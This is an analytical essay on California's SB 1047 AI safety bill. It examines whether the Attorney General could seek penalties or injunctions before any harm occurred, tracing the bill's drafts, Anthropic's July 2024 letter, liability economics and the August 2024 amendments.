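# The objection that SB 1047 let California's Attorney General sue before any harm occurred

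## What the bill let the Attorney General do before August 2024

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on February 7, 2024. Its sponsors, as California calls the outside groups that promote a bill, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May, according to *Votes* (2024), a page from the bill-tracking service LegiScan. The Assembly passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted.

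Critics objected that California's Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking the bill's rules before the breach had hurt anyone. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the AI company Anthropic asked in a July letter for a shift away from such "pre-harm enforcement". The objection's accuracy depends on which remedy the state sought and on which of the bill's many drafts it is applied to.

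### What developers had to do

The bill covered only very large models. The official April 16 text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or with enough computing to match the performance of such a model. By July, according to Foley & Lardner, the computing also had to cost more than $100 million. No existing model had reached the 10^26 threshold. The firm put the largest known training run, for Google's Gemini Ultra, at about half that number of operations.

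The bill aimed to prevent catastrophes it called "critical harm". In the April text, this meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from a model doing what would be a crime if a human did it; or a threat of comparable severity.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down completely. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol (SSP), a plan for managing catastrophic risk that named the tests it would run and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. It could not start training while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. After training, it had to test the model for dangerous capabilities. Before release, it had to put reasonable safeguards in place, and it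 could not release the model if such a risk remained. After release, a senior officer had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, and the developer had 72 hours to report any safety incident. A developer that could reasonably exclude dangerous capabilities in advance could claim a "limited duty exemption" from most of these requirements.

Developers would send their protocols, certificates and incident reports to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would issue guidance and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. They would not need approval from the Division or anyone else to train or release a model. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a staff analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 18 hearing, points out that the bill created no licensing regime.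 The bill relied mostly on the prospect of a lawsuit by the Attorney General to enforce developers' duties.

### The remedies in section 22606

Such a lawsuit would have been civil, not criminal, so prison was not at stake. In a civil case, a court can impose a civil penalty, which is money that a rule-breaker pays to the state. The penalty is for breaking the rule, so it does not inherently require a victim. The court can award damages, which go to people who suffered a loss and so make little sense before a loss has occurred. Punitive damages are an extra sum meant to punish especially bad conduct. The court can also grant injunctive relief, which is an order to do something or stop doing it, such as an order to withhold a model. A defendant who ignores an injunction is in contempt of court.

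Section 22606 of the bill's April text began by providing that if the Attorney General "finds that a person is violating this chapter", the Attorney General "may bring a civil action". This condition did not mention injury, and any limits on what the state could win had to come from the list of remedies that followed.

For civil penalties there was a ceiling and no other limit. A court could order a developer to pay up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, leaving out labor, for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for any later one. A model that cost $200 million to develop apart from salaries thus exposed its developer to a penalty of as much as $20 million the first time and $60 million after that. The section did not define where one violation ended and the next began, which matters a good deal when the second costs three times the first. (A later version, as the National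 Law Review describes it, kept the percentages but took them from the cost of computing power alone.)

The penalty provision had no harm condition, meaning wording that makes a remedy available only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The official digest at the head of the bill is consistent with this reading, since it describes the civil penalty as punishment for a violation and does not mention anyone getting hurt.

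The April text let courts grant "preventive relief", but "only in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety". Preventive relief meant injunctions, restraining orders and similar orders, including an order to delete the model and its weights. In spring 2024, the objection was therefore right about penalties but wrong about injunctions. The Attorney General could have sought millions of dollars over a paperwork failure that endangered nobody, but could not have obtained an injunction over it.

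The condition required only "harm" rather than "critical harm", so an injury far short of a catastrophe would have satisfied it. It also allowed an injunction before any injury if the danger was imminent. For example, if the Attorney General could show that a developer was about to release a model capable of helping to build a biological weapon, the state could have sought an injunction before anyone built one.

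It is less clear whether the harm condition applied to orders for a full shutdown. The condition governed relief "pursuant to this paragraph", meaning the paragraph on injunctions and deletion. Shutdown orders were in the next paragraph, along with damages and any other relief a court thought appropriate, and that paragraph had no harm condition. Read literally, the April text let the state have a model shut down without waiting for danger, even though it had to wait before having one deleted.

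It is hard to believe that anyone intended this, and the staff of two legislative committees read the section differently. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April 2 hearing, summarizes the bill as applying the harm condition to damages and shutdown orders as well. The Assembly staff's June summary has the same sentence. A judge might have agreed with them, since an order to shut a model down is in effect an injunction. But the wording itself does not support that reading, and a developer's lawyer reading the section that spring had some reason to worry about shutdown orders as well as penalties. Both summaries followed the wording on penalties, listing the 10 and 30 percent figures separately, after the sentence on harm, with no condition attached.

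### Violations without a victim

Most of the duties were to prepare, document and report, and a developer could fail at any of these without hurting anyone. The April text required the SSP to describe the developer's testing in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and to state its requirements clearly enough for a third party to check whether the developer had followed them. If a developer trained and released a model under a protocol that did not meet this standard, it would violate the chapter and could face the 10 percent penalty even if nothing went wrong. If somebody then stole a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, the theft would count as a safety incident whether or not the thief ever used them. Taking a week to report it would be a second violation, with a penalty ceiling of 30 percent.

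The Attorney General could also have sued over smaller lapses, such as a developer failing to review its SSP every year or to send the Division an updated copy within ten business days of revising it. The section covered any violation of "this chapter", which also required developers who sold access to a covered model to publish a uniform price schedule. On the face of the text, failing to publish that schedule carried the same maximum penalty as failing to have a safety plan. The chapter also required cloud companies to identify customers buying enough computing to train a covered model. The penalty formula fit these companies poorly, because it took a percentage of the cost of developing a model that the cloud company might not have helped develop.

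A court probably would not have imposed anything close to the maximum for a late copy or a missing price list. The percentages were ceilings, the bill said a court "may award" them, and by April the Attorney General had discretion over whether to sue. A developer that wrongly but in good faith claimed the limited duty exemption also stayed in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. The bill made no similar allowance for a good-faith mistake about whether an SSP was good enough.

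Developers had most to fear from a suit over an inadequate safety and security protocol, because the standard for a good one was a matter of judgment. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a protocol met that standard for a kind of model that did not yet exist. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff, who were broadly favorable to the bill, conceded that its language was "arguably overly vague" and that its many uses of "reasonable" raised concern about how to interpret it. An inadequate protocol is harder to establish than a missed deadline, and the Attorney General and the developer might argue about it for years, with a tenth of the development cost at stake and no accident for either side to cite.

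### From the February text to the July text

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it in February, already contained the penalty formula and the harm condition on injunctions. This first text was harsher in one respect, because it made a lawsuit compulsory on suspicion alone. It said that the Attorney General "shall commence" a civil action on "reasonable cause to believe" that someone was violating the chapter.

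The April 16 text replaced both phrases, so that the Attorney General had to find a violation first and could then choose whether to sue. Neither this nor the other changes made between February and April affected whether harm had to occur before a suit. Legislators added punitive damages as a remedy and dropped a clause that made all defendants jointly liable for the penalties. They kept a narrower rule for companies that structured themselves to avoid liability.

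There was little pressure in the Senate to weaken enforcement. In April, the Judiciary Committee's staff suggested that Wiener might "bolster" the role of the Attorney General and the Frontier Model Division, perhaps through government or third-party audits.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the June 18 hearing describes a series of amendments, including an end to the limited duty exemption and compulsory outside audits from 2028. It then lists what Wiener had agreed to keep working on, beginning with "restructuring the enforcement scheme" together with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. This one-line entry does not mention penalties or harm, and it is not evidence that Wiener had accepted the objection by then. But it does mean that section 22606 was open for rewriting five weeks before Anthropic sent its letter.

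The same analysis is a poor guide to how the section stood in June. Its summary of the Attorney General's powers repeats the Senate staff's summary of the March text almost word for word, including the phrase "reasonable cause to believe," which the April text had removed. The bill text at the back of the analysis omits section 22606. The summary lists the 10 and 30 percent penalties with no harm condition, but it may have copied them from the Senate summary.

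The privacy committee passed the bill 8 to 0 that day, the Judiciary Committee passed it 9 to 1 on July 2, and a new text followed on July 3. Anthropic's letter of July 23 addressed this version, since LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists no further amendment until August 19. Two law firms described the bill's remedies that month. Foley & Lardner listed injunctive and declaratory relief (a court's formal statement of who is in the right), orders to modify, shut down or delete a model, damages and attorneys' fees, but did not mention civil penalties. Orrick (2024), writing on July 19, listed civil penalties, damages and, "in special cases", orders to modify, shut down or delete models. Neither firm quoted the section, and Orrick did not explain what made a case special, so their summaries do not establish whether the July text still allowed a penalty without harm.

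According to Foley & Lardner, the July version of the bill still required developers to write and follow a safety and security protocol, review it every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It now also required the yearly certificate of compliance to come from an outside auditor. If anything, developers could break the rules without harming anyone in more ways than under the April version.

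## The argument against penalties before harm

Anthropic (2024) set out the fullest case against pre-harm enforcement in its July 23 letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company was open to regulation. It wrote that developers lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, that AI systems would probably soon be capable of catastrophic harm, and that every large developer should have something like an SSP. Its promise to support the bill applied only if legislators made all the changes it proposed.

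Anthropic complained in its letter that the state could sue for large penalties over an inadequate safety and security protocol, "even if no actual harm has occurred". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), in an August 2 letter to Wiener, read the July text as allowing penalties of 10 and 30 percent for violations and mentioned no harm condition. These letters are better evidence that the July text still allowed penalties without harm than the law firms' summaries are, though both came from opponents and neither is the statute.

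The company argues that nobody yet knows the best way to make advanced AI safe, so a state agency that sets standards now may choose the wrong ones. Large penalties for missing those standards would keep developers following poor practices when they should be looking for better ones. In its view, liability after a catastrophe would work better because it gives developers a reason to prevent one and leaves the choice of methods to the people who know the technology.

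### What Anthropic asked for

The amendments Anthropic proposed to the legislature would have kept pre-harm enforcement in three situations: when a developer failed to develop, publish or implement a safety and security protocol (SSP), when it made materially false statements about its SSP, and when there was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety. The developer alone would decide what its SSP contained.

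A summary earlier in the letter gives the state a narrower role, checking only that companies publish an SSP and do not misrepresent whether they follow it. If a developer ignored its own plan but did not lie about it, the state could sue under the list, because of the word "implement", but not under the summary. The list is the better guide, since Anthropic presented it as the specific changes it wanted.

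After a catastrophe, the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol would help a court decide whether the developer had exercised "reasonable care". If the protocol fell short of best practices in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe, the developer would share liability even when someone else had misused the model. Anthropic acknowledged that courts would not hold a laptop manufacturer responsible for a terrorist's use of a laptop, but argued that AI is different because developers can train a model to refuse.

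In its letter, Anthropic did not separate penalties from court orders. It objected to penalties, but its list of three situations covered "enforcement" in general. The third situation resembles the April text's harm condition on injunctions, with the word "catastrophic" added. In the other two, the state could have acted without any apparent danger, and Anthropic did not specify whether the state could seek a penalty, an injunction or both. The only court order it asked to change was the deletion of a model, which it wanted to replace with "Full Securing", keeping a few copies of the weights in highly secure storage.

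Anthropic also wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division, drop the references to perjury, and remove the rules on pricing and on cloud companies' customers. Under its proposals, developers would publish a redacted SSP but no longer file one with the state, and they would have 15 days to report a safety incident, up from 72 hours.

### Whether anyone knew enough to set standards

Anthropic cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy as evidence that there was no settled practice. The policy is a voluntary plan that calls for stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. It was less than a year old, and Anthropic described it as the first of its kind in the industry. The company's leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting it, but they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

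This is one company's account of its own experience, and the letter gives no example of an ambiguity, but the account is believable. The situation had not changed much a year later. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, found little consensus on how to make AI systems safer beyond broad ideas such as audits, testing and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

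But even in a field without best practices, almost anyone would consider a plan inadequate if it had no test for whether a model could help with biological weapons. Anthropic reported that its policy had been effective and a reasonable burden after two major launches, and 16 companies had committed in May 2024 to publish similar frameworks. The Attorney General might have sued only over plainly inadequate plans. Wiener told the Assembly Judiciary Committee on July 2 that the office could not "run around suing everyone" and would act only in the most extreme cases, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024).

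A developer could not have relied on the Attorney General to sue only over hopeless safety plans. The "reasonable assurance" standard also covered debatable ones, and a later Attorney General might have had more staff or different priorities.

Anthropic's second step, that the state might choose the wrong standards, was mainly about the Frontier Model Division. The company called the Division's mandate broad and vague, noted that it had no experience building frontier models, and worried that its decisions might follow a political agenda. This criticism overstates the Division's power. Developers wrote their own SSPs under the bill, and by Anthropic's own description they only had to "consider" state guidance, so a developer with a better idea could use it instead.

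A developer might not have felt free to depart from the Division's guidance. In discussing guidelines for open-source models, Andreessen Horowitz warned that courts and regulators often use nonbinding state guidelines as a sign of what is reasonable. A developer that departed from the guidance might therefore have had to persuade a judge that it knew better than the state.

Anthropic's own proposal has the same problem, but only after a catastrophe, when a court would decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. This is a negligence rule. Steven Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that under such a rule, a court has to determine both how much care was appropriate and how much the defendant took. Under strict liability, whoever caused the harm pays regardless of care, so the court only has to observe the harm. If nobody knows what a good SSP looks like, a judge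 will struggle to find that a particular one fell short. A judge ruling after the disaster would still have the advantage of learning from the accident, and perhaps from several more years of industry practice, while an Attorney General suing before harm would have neither.

### Whether penalties would entrench poor practice

Anthropic's warning about "locking the industry in" to poor practices concerned the requirement to describe tests precisely enough for outsiders to reproduce them, a narrower issue than penalties. The company called SSPs "wet clay" and added that a developer could not specify every test in full before a training run that might last months. It wrote only that enforcing mistaken standards would lead to ineffective or burdensome compliance. The idea that penalties would lock in poor practices is therefore partly an inference from the letter, though a natural one.

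The argument has some support in economics. Shavell notes that when courts may misjudge how careful someone was, people may take excessive care to avoid a mistaken finding of negligence. A developer worried about a penalty has a similar reason to copy whatever plan the Attorney General has already accepted, even if its own researchers prefer another. Andreessen Horowitz expected the sworn compliance certificates to have a similar effect. It predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every risk they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative.

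The yearly review, however, gave developers a chance to replace a test with a better one. Outsiders can also find faults more easily in a test they can reproduce. Poor tests may last longer if they are vague than if they are precise.

Companies can also behave defensively without a regulator. Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers often brought in lawyers early to keep findings about a breach out of later lawsuits. They expect AI liability to encourage symbolic safeguards in a similar way. Developers might therefore write their plans with lawyers in mind whether or not the state could sue before harm occurred. The worry about entrenchment most directly supports smaller penalties, which Anthropic did not ask for.

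### Whether liability after a catastrophe would deter

Economists of law have long studied the choice between punishing unsafe conduct and making people pay for harm. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

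Developers understand their models better than the state does, which gives Anthropic a good argument against penalties before harm. Cost also supports its position, since nobody has to litigate under a liability system until something goes wrong. For this reason, *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* favors lawsuits over regulation for very unlikely events. But it favors regulation where companies are too poor to pay for the injuries they cause, and an AI catastrophe could be both very unlikely and far too expensive for any company to pay for.

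Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, shows how much inability to pay matters. Suppose a company spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident is *p*(*x*), and an accident would do harm *h*. The best outcome for society is the lowest total of *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But the company can lose no more than its assets, *y*, and there is only a probability *q* that anyone will sue it. It therefore minimizes

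*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*).

A developer takes the level of care appropriate to an accident whose cost equals the chance of a lawsuit times the harm or the developer's assets, whichever is smaller. A developer with $10 billion in assets that is certain to be sued will prepare for a $10 billion accident, whether the real one would cost $200 billion or $2 trillion. If the chance of a lawsuit is only one in two, perhaps because the harm is hard to trace to a particular model, it will prepare for a $5 billion accident.

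This objection does not hold for every catastrophe the bill covered. A company worth tens of billions could pay for damage at the bill's $500 million threshold, so Anthropic's proposal gives a proper incentive for disasters of that size. The argument for deterrence through liability weakens as disasters get larger. The essay *Foom Liability*, which considers accidents up to human extinction, offers a guess that liability provides about a tenth of the ideal incentive. A penalty before harm avoids this problem because a developer that spent $100 million on computing can afford to pay $10 million.

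Regulation is also flawed in Shavell's model, because the regulator cannot tell one company's risk from another's and must set a single standard that is too strict for safer companies and too lax for more dangerous ones. Shavell concludes that it is usually best to combine regulation with liability. The standard can then be lower than it would need to be under regulation alone, because liability leads riskier companies to do more than the minimum. But if companies could pay for only a small part of the harm, adding liability achieves nothing and safety depends entirely on the standard.

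Both the July bill and Anthropic's version combined requirements before harm with liability after it. They differed in how much the state could require before any harm. Anthropic's minimum was very low, because a developer could have met it by publishing a thin plan and following it. A thin plan would count against the developer in court after a catastrophe, but by then the company might have no money left to pay damages. Shavell's model can't be used to determine how high the minimum should have been, because it assumes that the regulator knows how risks vary across the industry, and nobody knew that about AI.

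Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* agrees that a company has no financial reason to worry about harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt it, and proposes punitive damages as a remedy. These could help only if courts awarded them after smaller accidents that the company would survive, and somebody would still have to get hurt first.

Compulsory insurance could put pressure on developers before any harm occurred, because an insurer that might have to pay for a catastrophe has reason to inspect them and charge careless ones more. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sees real potential for this in frontier AI, but only if the government requires developers to buy cover for catastrophes and stops them from insuring with companies they own. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks. Schwarcz and Wolff are much more doubtful, because insurers would have few past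 incidents to base prices on and no agreed list of safeguards to demand. Anthropic's letter did not propose compulsory insurance.

A second objection is that the threat of a penalty after harm works only on developers who believe they might face one. Anthropic presented this as an advantage because honest skeptics could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". But most of the peril would fall on other people. An extension of Shavell's model shows that a company with limited assets takes even less care if it also underestimates the risk, and that a better-informed regulator can correct this. A state agency in 2024 may not have been better informed than a skeptical developer. An insurer is another possible check, since it need not share the developer's optimism, and *Foom Liability* relies on that point.

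The third objection is that liability comes too late. Damon Connolly, a member of the Assembly, asked at the July 2 hearing, "do we wait for a catastrophe before regulating for safety". Damages do not bring anyone back, and Anthropic itself thought the danger was probably near. If so, a catastrophe might arrive before the best practices that it expected to emerge over time. (State standards written in a hurry might have been no better.)

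Anthropic would have answered Connolly by pointing to its third situation, in which the state could still act against an imminent catastrophic risk. But the Attorney General would first have had to learn of the risk, and Anthropic's amendments would have made that harder. There would have been no Division to collect SSPs and certificates, and incident reports could have come 12 days later. The bill would have protected whistleblowers only if they reported false statements or failures to follow the SSP. An employee who believed that a model was dangerous even though the company was fully following its weak SSP would have had to rely on existing labor law.

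### What other opponents objected to

Before mid-August, few of the bill's other opponents objected to the timing of penalties. In March, the California Chamber of Commerce and seven other business groups wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee (CalChamber, 2024). They called the bill's standards vague, arguing for example that nobody could tell what a "reasonable margin for safety" was, and objected to criminal liability for perjury in certificates that they said demanded an impossible degree of certainty. They also objected to the size of the penalties, which could "amount to many millions", but did not argue that the state should have to wait for harm. In a similar letter in May, published by the trade association SIIA (2024), a coalition objected to vague requirements, harsh penalties and possible criminal liability.

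The March coalition also disagreed with Anthropic about liability after a catastrophe. The coalition wanted it to rest with the user who intended the harm, while Anthropic's proposal would have made developers share liability for other people's misuse. Laura Bennett, who spoke for the Chamber on July 2, compared the bill to holding an engine designer responsible for any dangerous car that someone else might build with the engine. Anthropic had rejected this kind of comparison for AI. The Chamber could therefore have opposed the bill even if it had included all the changes Anthropic wanted on pre-harm enforcement.

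Andreessen Horowitz objected to vagueness, to the perjury provision and to new civil liability in general. It also argued that American technology companies had always been free to do research and development with little regulation until they released a product, and that SB 1047 would regulate them before that. Anthropic's objection to penalties before harm would cover a developer that released a model under an inadequate SSP and hurt nobody, but Andreessen Horowitz's objection to regulation before release would not.

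Anthropic was willing to make an SSP compulsory at once, but Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said at the July 2 hearing that it was "too early" for any mandate, because both the risks and the tests for them were still hypothetical. He said governments had not regulated cars in 1900. He wanted them to fund research into good tests first, which companies would then use under pressure from the public and their peers. Wiener replied that by the time cars were regulated in the 1960s, a massive number of people had died.

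The argument closest to Anthropic's at that hearing came from Joe Patterson, a member of the Assembly, who supported testing but wondered whether the penalties were "heavy handed" for something that companies were not yet testing. CalMatters' transcript is garbled at one point in Wiener's answer, but Wiener seems to have told him that the state could sue only if a developer had neglected its duties and catastrophic harm had followed. Earlier in the hearing, Wiener had said that violating a provision of the bill was enough for the state to sue. The April text supports the earlier statement. Wiener accepted committee amendments that day to restructure the enforcement section, but Anthropic was still objecting to penalties without harm three weeks later.

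## What the August 2024 amendments changed

SB 1047's final rules on enforcement almost certainly date from August 19, 2024, when the text of a large set of amendments appeared. Wiener had announced the amendments on August 15, the day the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill 11 to 3. Legislators amended the bill again on August 22, but according to LexBlog, those changes seemed to concern only the membership of the Board of Frontier Models, which was to approve the state's regulations under the bill. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows no change to section 22606, which contains the enforcement rules, between August 22 and the version sent to Newsom. According to LegiPlex's bill history, the Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments 30 to 9 the next day.

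Wiener told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account. In his press release, he described them as narrowing pre-harm enforcement without eliminating it. That fairly describes the change to penalties, but the amendments also made it easier for the state to get a court order before any harm occurred.

### The final section 22606

Section 22606 of the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), began by allowing the Attorney General to sue "for a violation of this chapter". As in the April version, the state could sue without showing harm, and the limits were in the list of remedies.

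The amendments limited the civil penalty to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage, or the theft or misappropriation of property, or that constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average cloud prices, or 30 percent for a later violation. The state could still seek a penalty before any harm occurred, but only if the violation posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

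If a developer skipped a test and its model later injured someone, the word "causes" would have required the Attorney General to show in court that the injury resulted from skipping the test. The wording on danger was looser. It is unclear whether "imminent" described only the risk or also the threat, and a threat that did not have to be imminent would have been easier to prove.

The amended bill listed "Injunctive or declaratory relief" fourth among the remedies, with no harm condition. This reversed the April position, under which the state needed harm or an imminent threat to obtain an injunction but not a penalty.

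The bill's sponsors presented the change to injunctions as a simplification. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at one sponsor, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that it brought the bill closer to existing California law, and that the bill no longer named full shutdown or deletion as remedies. But a judge could still have ordered shutdown or deletion, either as an injunction or under the last item in the list of remedies, which allowed any other relief the court considered appropriate. Developers therefore lost the protection of the April text, which had made deletion conditional on harm.

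The Attorney General could also recover damages, punitive damages and attorney's fees, so a developer that lost a case over a violation that had caused no harm might have had to pay the state's legal costs.

### What the usual summary left out

TechCrunch reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices "before a catastrophic event has occurred", but that the state could still seek an injunction against an operation it found dangerous (quoted in Slashdot's *California Weakens Bill To Prevent AI Disasters Before Final Vote*).

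This summary greatly overstates the harm required for a penalty. A single broken arm or damaged computer would have been enough if the developer's violation caused it. The penalty clause did not require a "critical harm", the bill's term for a catastrophe.

The definition of critical harm had exceptions, such as harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. These exceptions did not apply to the penalty clause, so a developer could have faced a penalty for an injury that the bill would not have counted as a critical harm no matter how many people it affected. Even a small injury would have been enough, but the Attorney General would also have had to prove a violation, and most of the developer's duties concerned the risk of critical harm.

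The summary also omits three kinds of penalty that had no harm condition:

- Companies that operated large computing clusters faced up to $50,000 for a first violation of the rules on identifying customers and $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.
- Auditors faced penalties under the same clause if they broke the auditing rules intentionally or recklessly.
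- Developers and their contractors faced the penalties in the state's Labor Code if they silenced or retaliated against whistleblowers in a way that also violated that code.

The clause on auditors was poorly drafted. It singled out auditors who violated paragraph (6) of the auditing rules, but that paragraph required developers to publish the audit report, and the ban on misrepresentations by auditors was in paragraph (7). The mistake probably would not have protected a dishonest auditor, because the clause also covered intentional violations of the other paragraphs. It is less clear what an auditor would have owed for a first offense, since the $50,000 limit mentioned only the section on computing clusters.

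The penalties for cloud companies and auditors were small next to the 10 percent penalty for a company that had spent $100 million on training. But they show that legislators had not adopted a general rule against imposing penalties before harm occurred.

### Whether an injunction required threatened harm

Calvin's overview stated that under existing California law, courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. If so, removing the bill's harm condition would have made little difference, because judges would have applied a similar condition anyway. But California courts apply a test that is easier to meet when a government sues under a law that specifically provides for injunctions.

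In the leading case, Imperial County had given IT Corporation a permit for a hazardous waste disposal site. The trial court read the permit as covering mainly waste from geothermal plants and pesticide use, but the county's planning director found that about 66 percent of the waste received over two months came from other industries. The county asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that lasts until trial. The company argued that the judge should have weighed the harm to each side. The county answered that it did not have to show any actual harm, because its zoning law provided for injunctions.

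The California Supreme Court took a middle position in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983). Chief Justice Bird wrote for a unanimous court that a legislature that authorizes injunctions against an activity has already decided that the activity will do significant public harm. If the government shows a reasonable probability that it will win at trial, the judge therefore presumes that the potential harm to the public outweighs that to the defendant. If the defendant then shows that the injunction would do it "grave or irreparable harm", the judge has to compare the actual harm to each side.

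Under this test, the Attorney General could have obtained a preliminary injunction by showing that a developer had probably violated SB 1047, without first proving that the violation threatened irreparable injury. The state would have needed evidence of actual harm only if the developer first showed that the injunction would gravely damage the developer.

A developer would have struggled to show grave or irreparable harm if the order only required it to publish a document or run a test. In the waste case, the injunction cost the company substantial revenue, but the court did not consider this grave or irreparable because the company could still accept the waste its permit allowed. A developer ordered to withdraw its main product would have had a better argument. The judge would then have compared the actual harms, and the state's case would have been weaker if the model had shown no sign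 of danger. Calvin's description is closer to the truth in that situation.

The decision was about a zoning ordinance, but Bird stated the principle for "a statute or ordinance" and relied on cases involving other laws. That would have weakened a developer's argument that the decision did not apply to an AI law. In one of those cases, *People v. Pacific Land Research Co.* (1977), the same court had recited the usual test, including the comparison of harms, but decided the case only on how likely the state was to win. The waste decision did not settle what the state must show for a permanent injunction, but by that stage the state would have proved the violation at trial.

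One better argument for the sponsors' reading is that some California laws, such as *Public Resources Code section 48501*, explicitly excuse the state from proving irreparable damage, and SB 1047 did not. A developer could have argued from this that legislators meant to keep the requirement. But the Imperial County ordinance also had no such clause, at least in the passages Bird quoted, and the county still benefited from the presumption. Section 48501 removes the issue of irreparable damage altogether, whereas the *IT Corp.* rule lets a defendant raise it.

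Calvin's statement therefore describes the wrong test for a suit by the Attorney General under the final section 22606. In such a suit, the state could usually have relied on a presumption of harm.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on the computing power to train a covered model. In its SSP, the developer promises to test whether the model can help carry out cyberattacks, but it releases the model without doing so. Nobody is hurt, and no harm appears imminent. The developer would have violated both the April and the final text, because both required it to implement its SSP as written.

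This comparison assumes that computing was the only development cost apart from labor, that it was priced at average cloud rates, and that the developer had no earlier violations and no exemption. It also assumes that each text was in force at the time and that everything happened after January 1, 2026, a date in the final penalty clause. The table shows the maximum penalty and whether an injunction was available, for this case and three variations.

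| What happened | April: penalty | April: injunction | Final text: penalty | Final text: injunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped test, nobody hurt | $20 million | No | None | Yes |
| Skipped security test, weights stolen as a result | $20 million | Probably | $20 million | Yes |
| Skipped test, minor property damage as a result | $20 million | Yes | $20 million | Yes |
| Refusal to file or publish the SSP | $20 million | No | None | Yes |

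In the original case, the amendments removed a possible $20 million penalty but allowed the Attorney General to ask a court to order the test, and perhaps to suspend the model until the results came in. The Attorney General might also have sought a penalty, arguing that releasing an untested model was itself a threat to public safety. That would have been hard to prove, because the missing test was the best way to tell whether the model was dangerous. If a court ordered the test and the model failed it, the state would have had a much stronger case for a penalty.

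In the case of the stolen weights, suppose the developer skipped a security test and a thief got in through the weakness the test would have found. The final penalty clause covered a violation that caused theft, so the developer could have owed up to $20 million even if the thief never used the model. The wording supports this reading, though a judge might have been reluctant to penalize a developer for the theft of its own property. The clause specified bodily harm to "another human" but did not say the property had to belong to someone else, and the bill elsewhere listed theft and misappropriation of model weights as a safety incident. If the developer had skipped only the cyberattack test, it would have owed no penalty, because skipping that test would not have caused the theft.

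For property damage, suppose the model deletes $5,000 worth of a customer's files because of a fault that the skipped test would have caught. The maximum penalty is again $20 million, or 4,000 times the damage, because it depended on the cost of computing rather than the size of the loss. A court could have awarded much less, but the developer could still have faced a penalty without a catastrophe, contrary to the summary that penalties would come only after one.

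For the duty in the last row, the April text required a developer to give its SSP to the Frontier Model Division, while the final text required it to publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the Attorney General. A developer that refused would no longer have faced a penalty unless its refusal caused harm or danger, and it is hard to imagine how it could. But an injunction ordering the developer to comply would have been one of the easiest to obtain, since the violation would be obvious and the order would place little burden on the developer.

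### How the final text compared with Anthropic's requests

Legislators limited penalties more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state act before harm against developers that published no SSP, ignored their SSP or lied about it. Under the final text, a developer could have trained a covered model without an SSP and faced no penalty until the violation caused harm or imminent danger. Until then, the state could only have asked a court to order compliance. Anthropic had not specified whether it meant penalties, injunctions or both, so the final text may have left the state with less power than the company was prepared to accept.

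False statements are a clearer example, because an injunction does little about a lie a developer has already told. The final text prohibited misleading statements about an SSP if they violated other state law, but section 22606 set no separate penalty for a lie to the public that caused no harm. The amendments also renamed the yearly certificates "statements of compliance" and removed their reference to perjury. The Attorney General could still have sued under other laws on false statements, which section 22606 left in force.

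The final text set a lower threshold of harm than Anthropic wanted, allowing penalties for minor injuries and for imminent risks that were not catastrophic. Legislators also kept the rules on cloud companies' customers, although Anthropic had wanted those rules removed, and attached penalties for violations even when no harm occurred.

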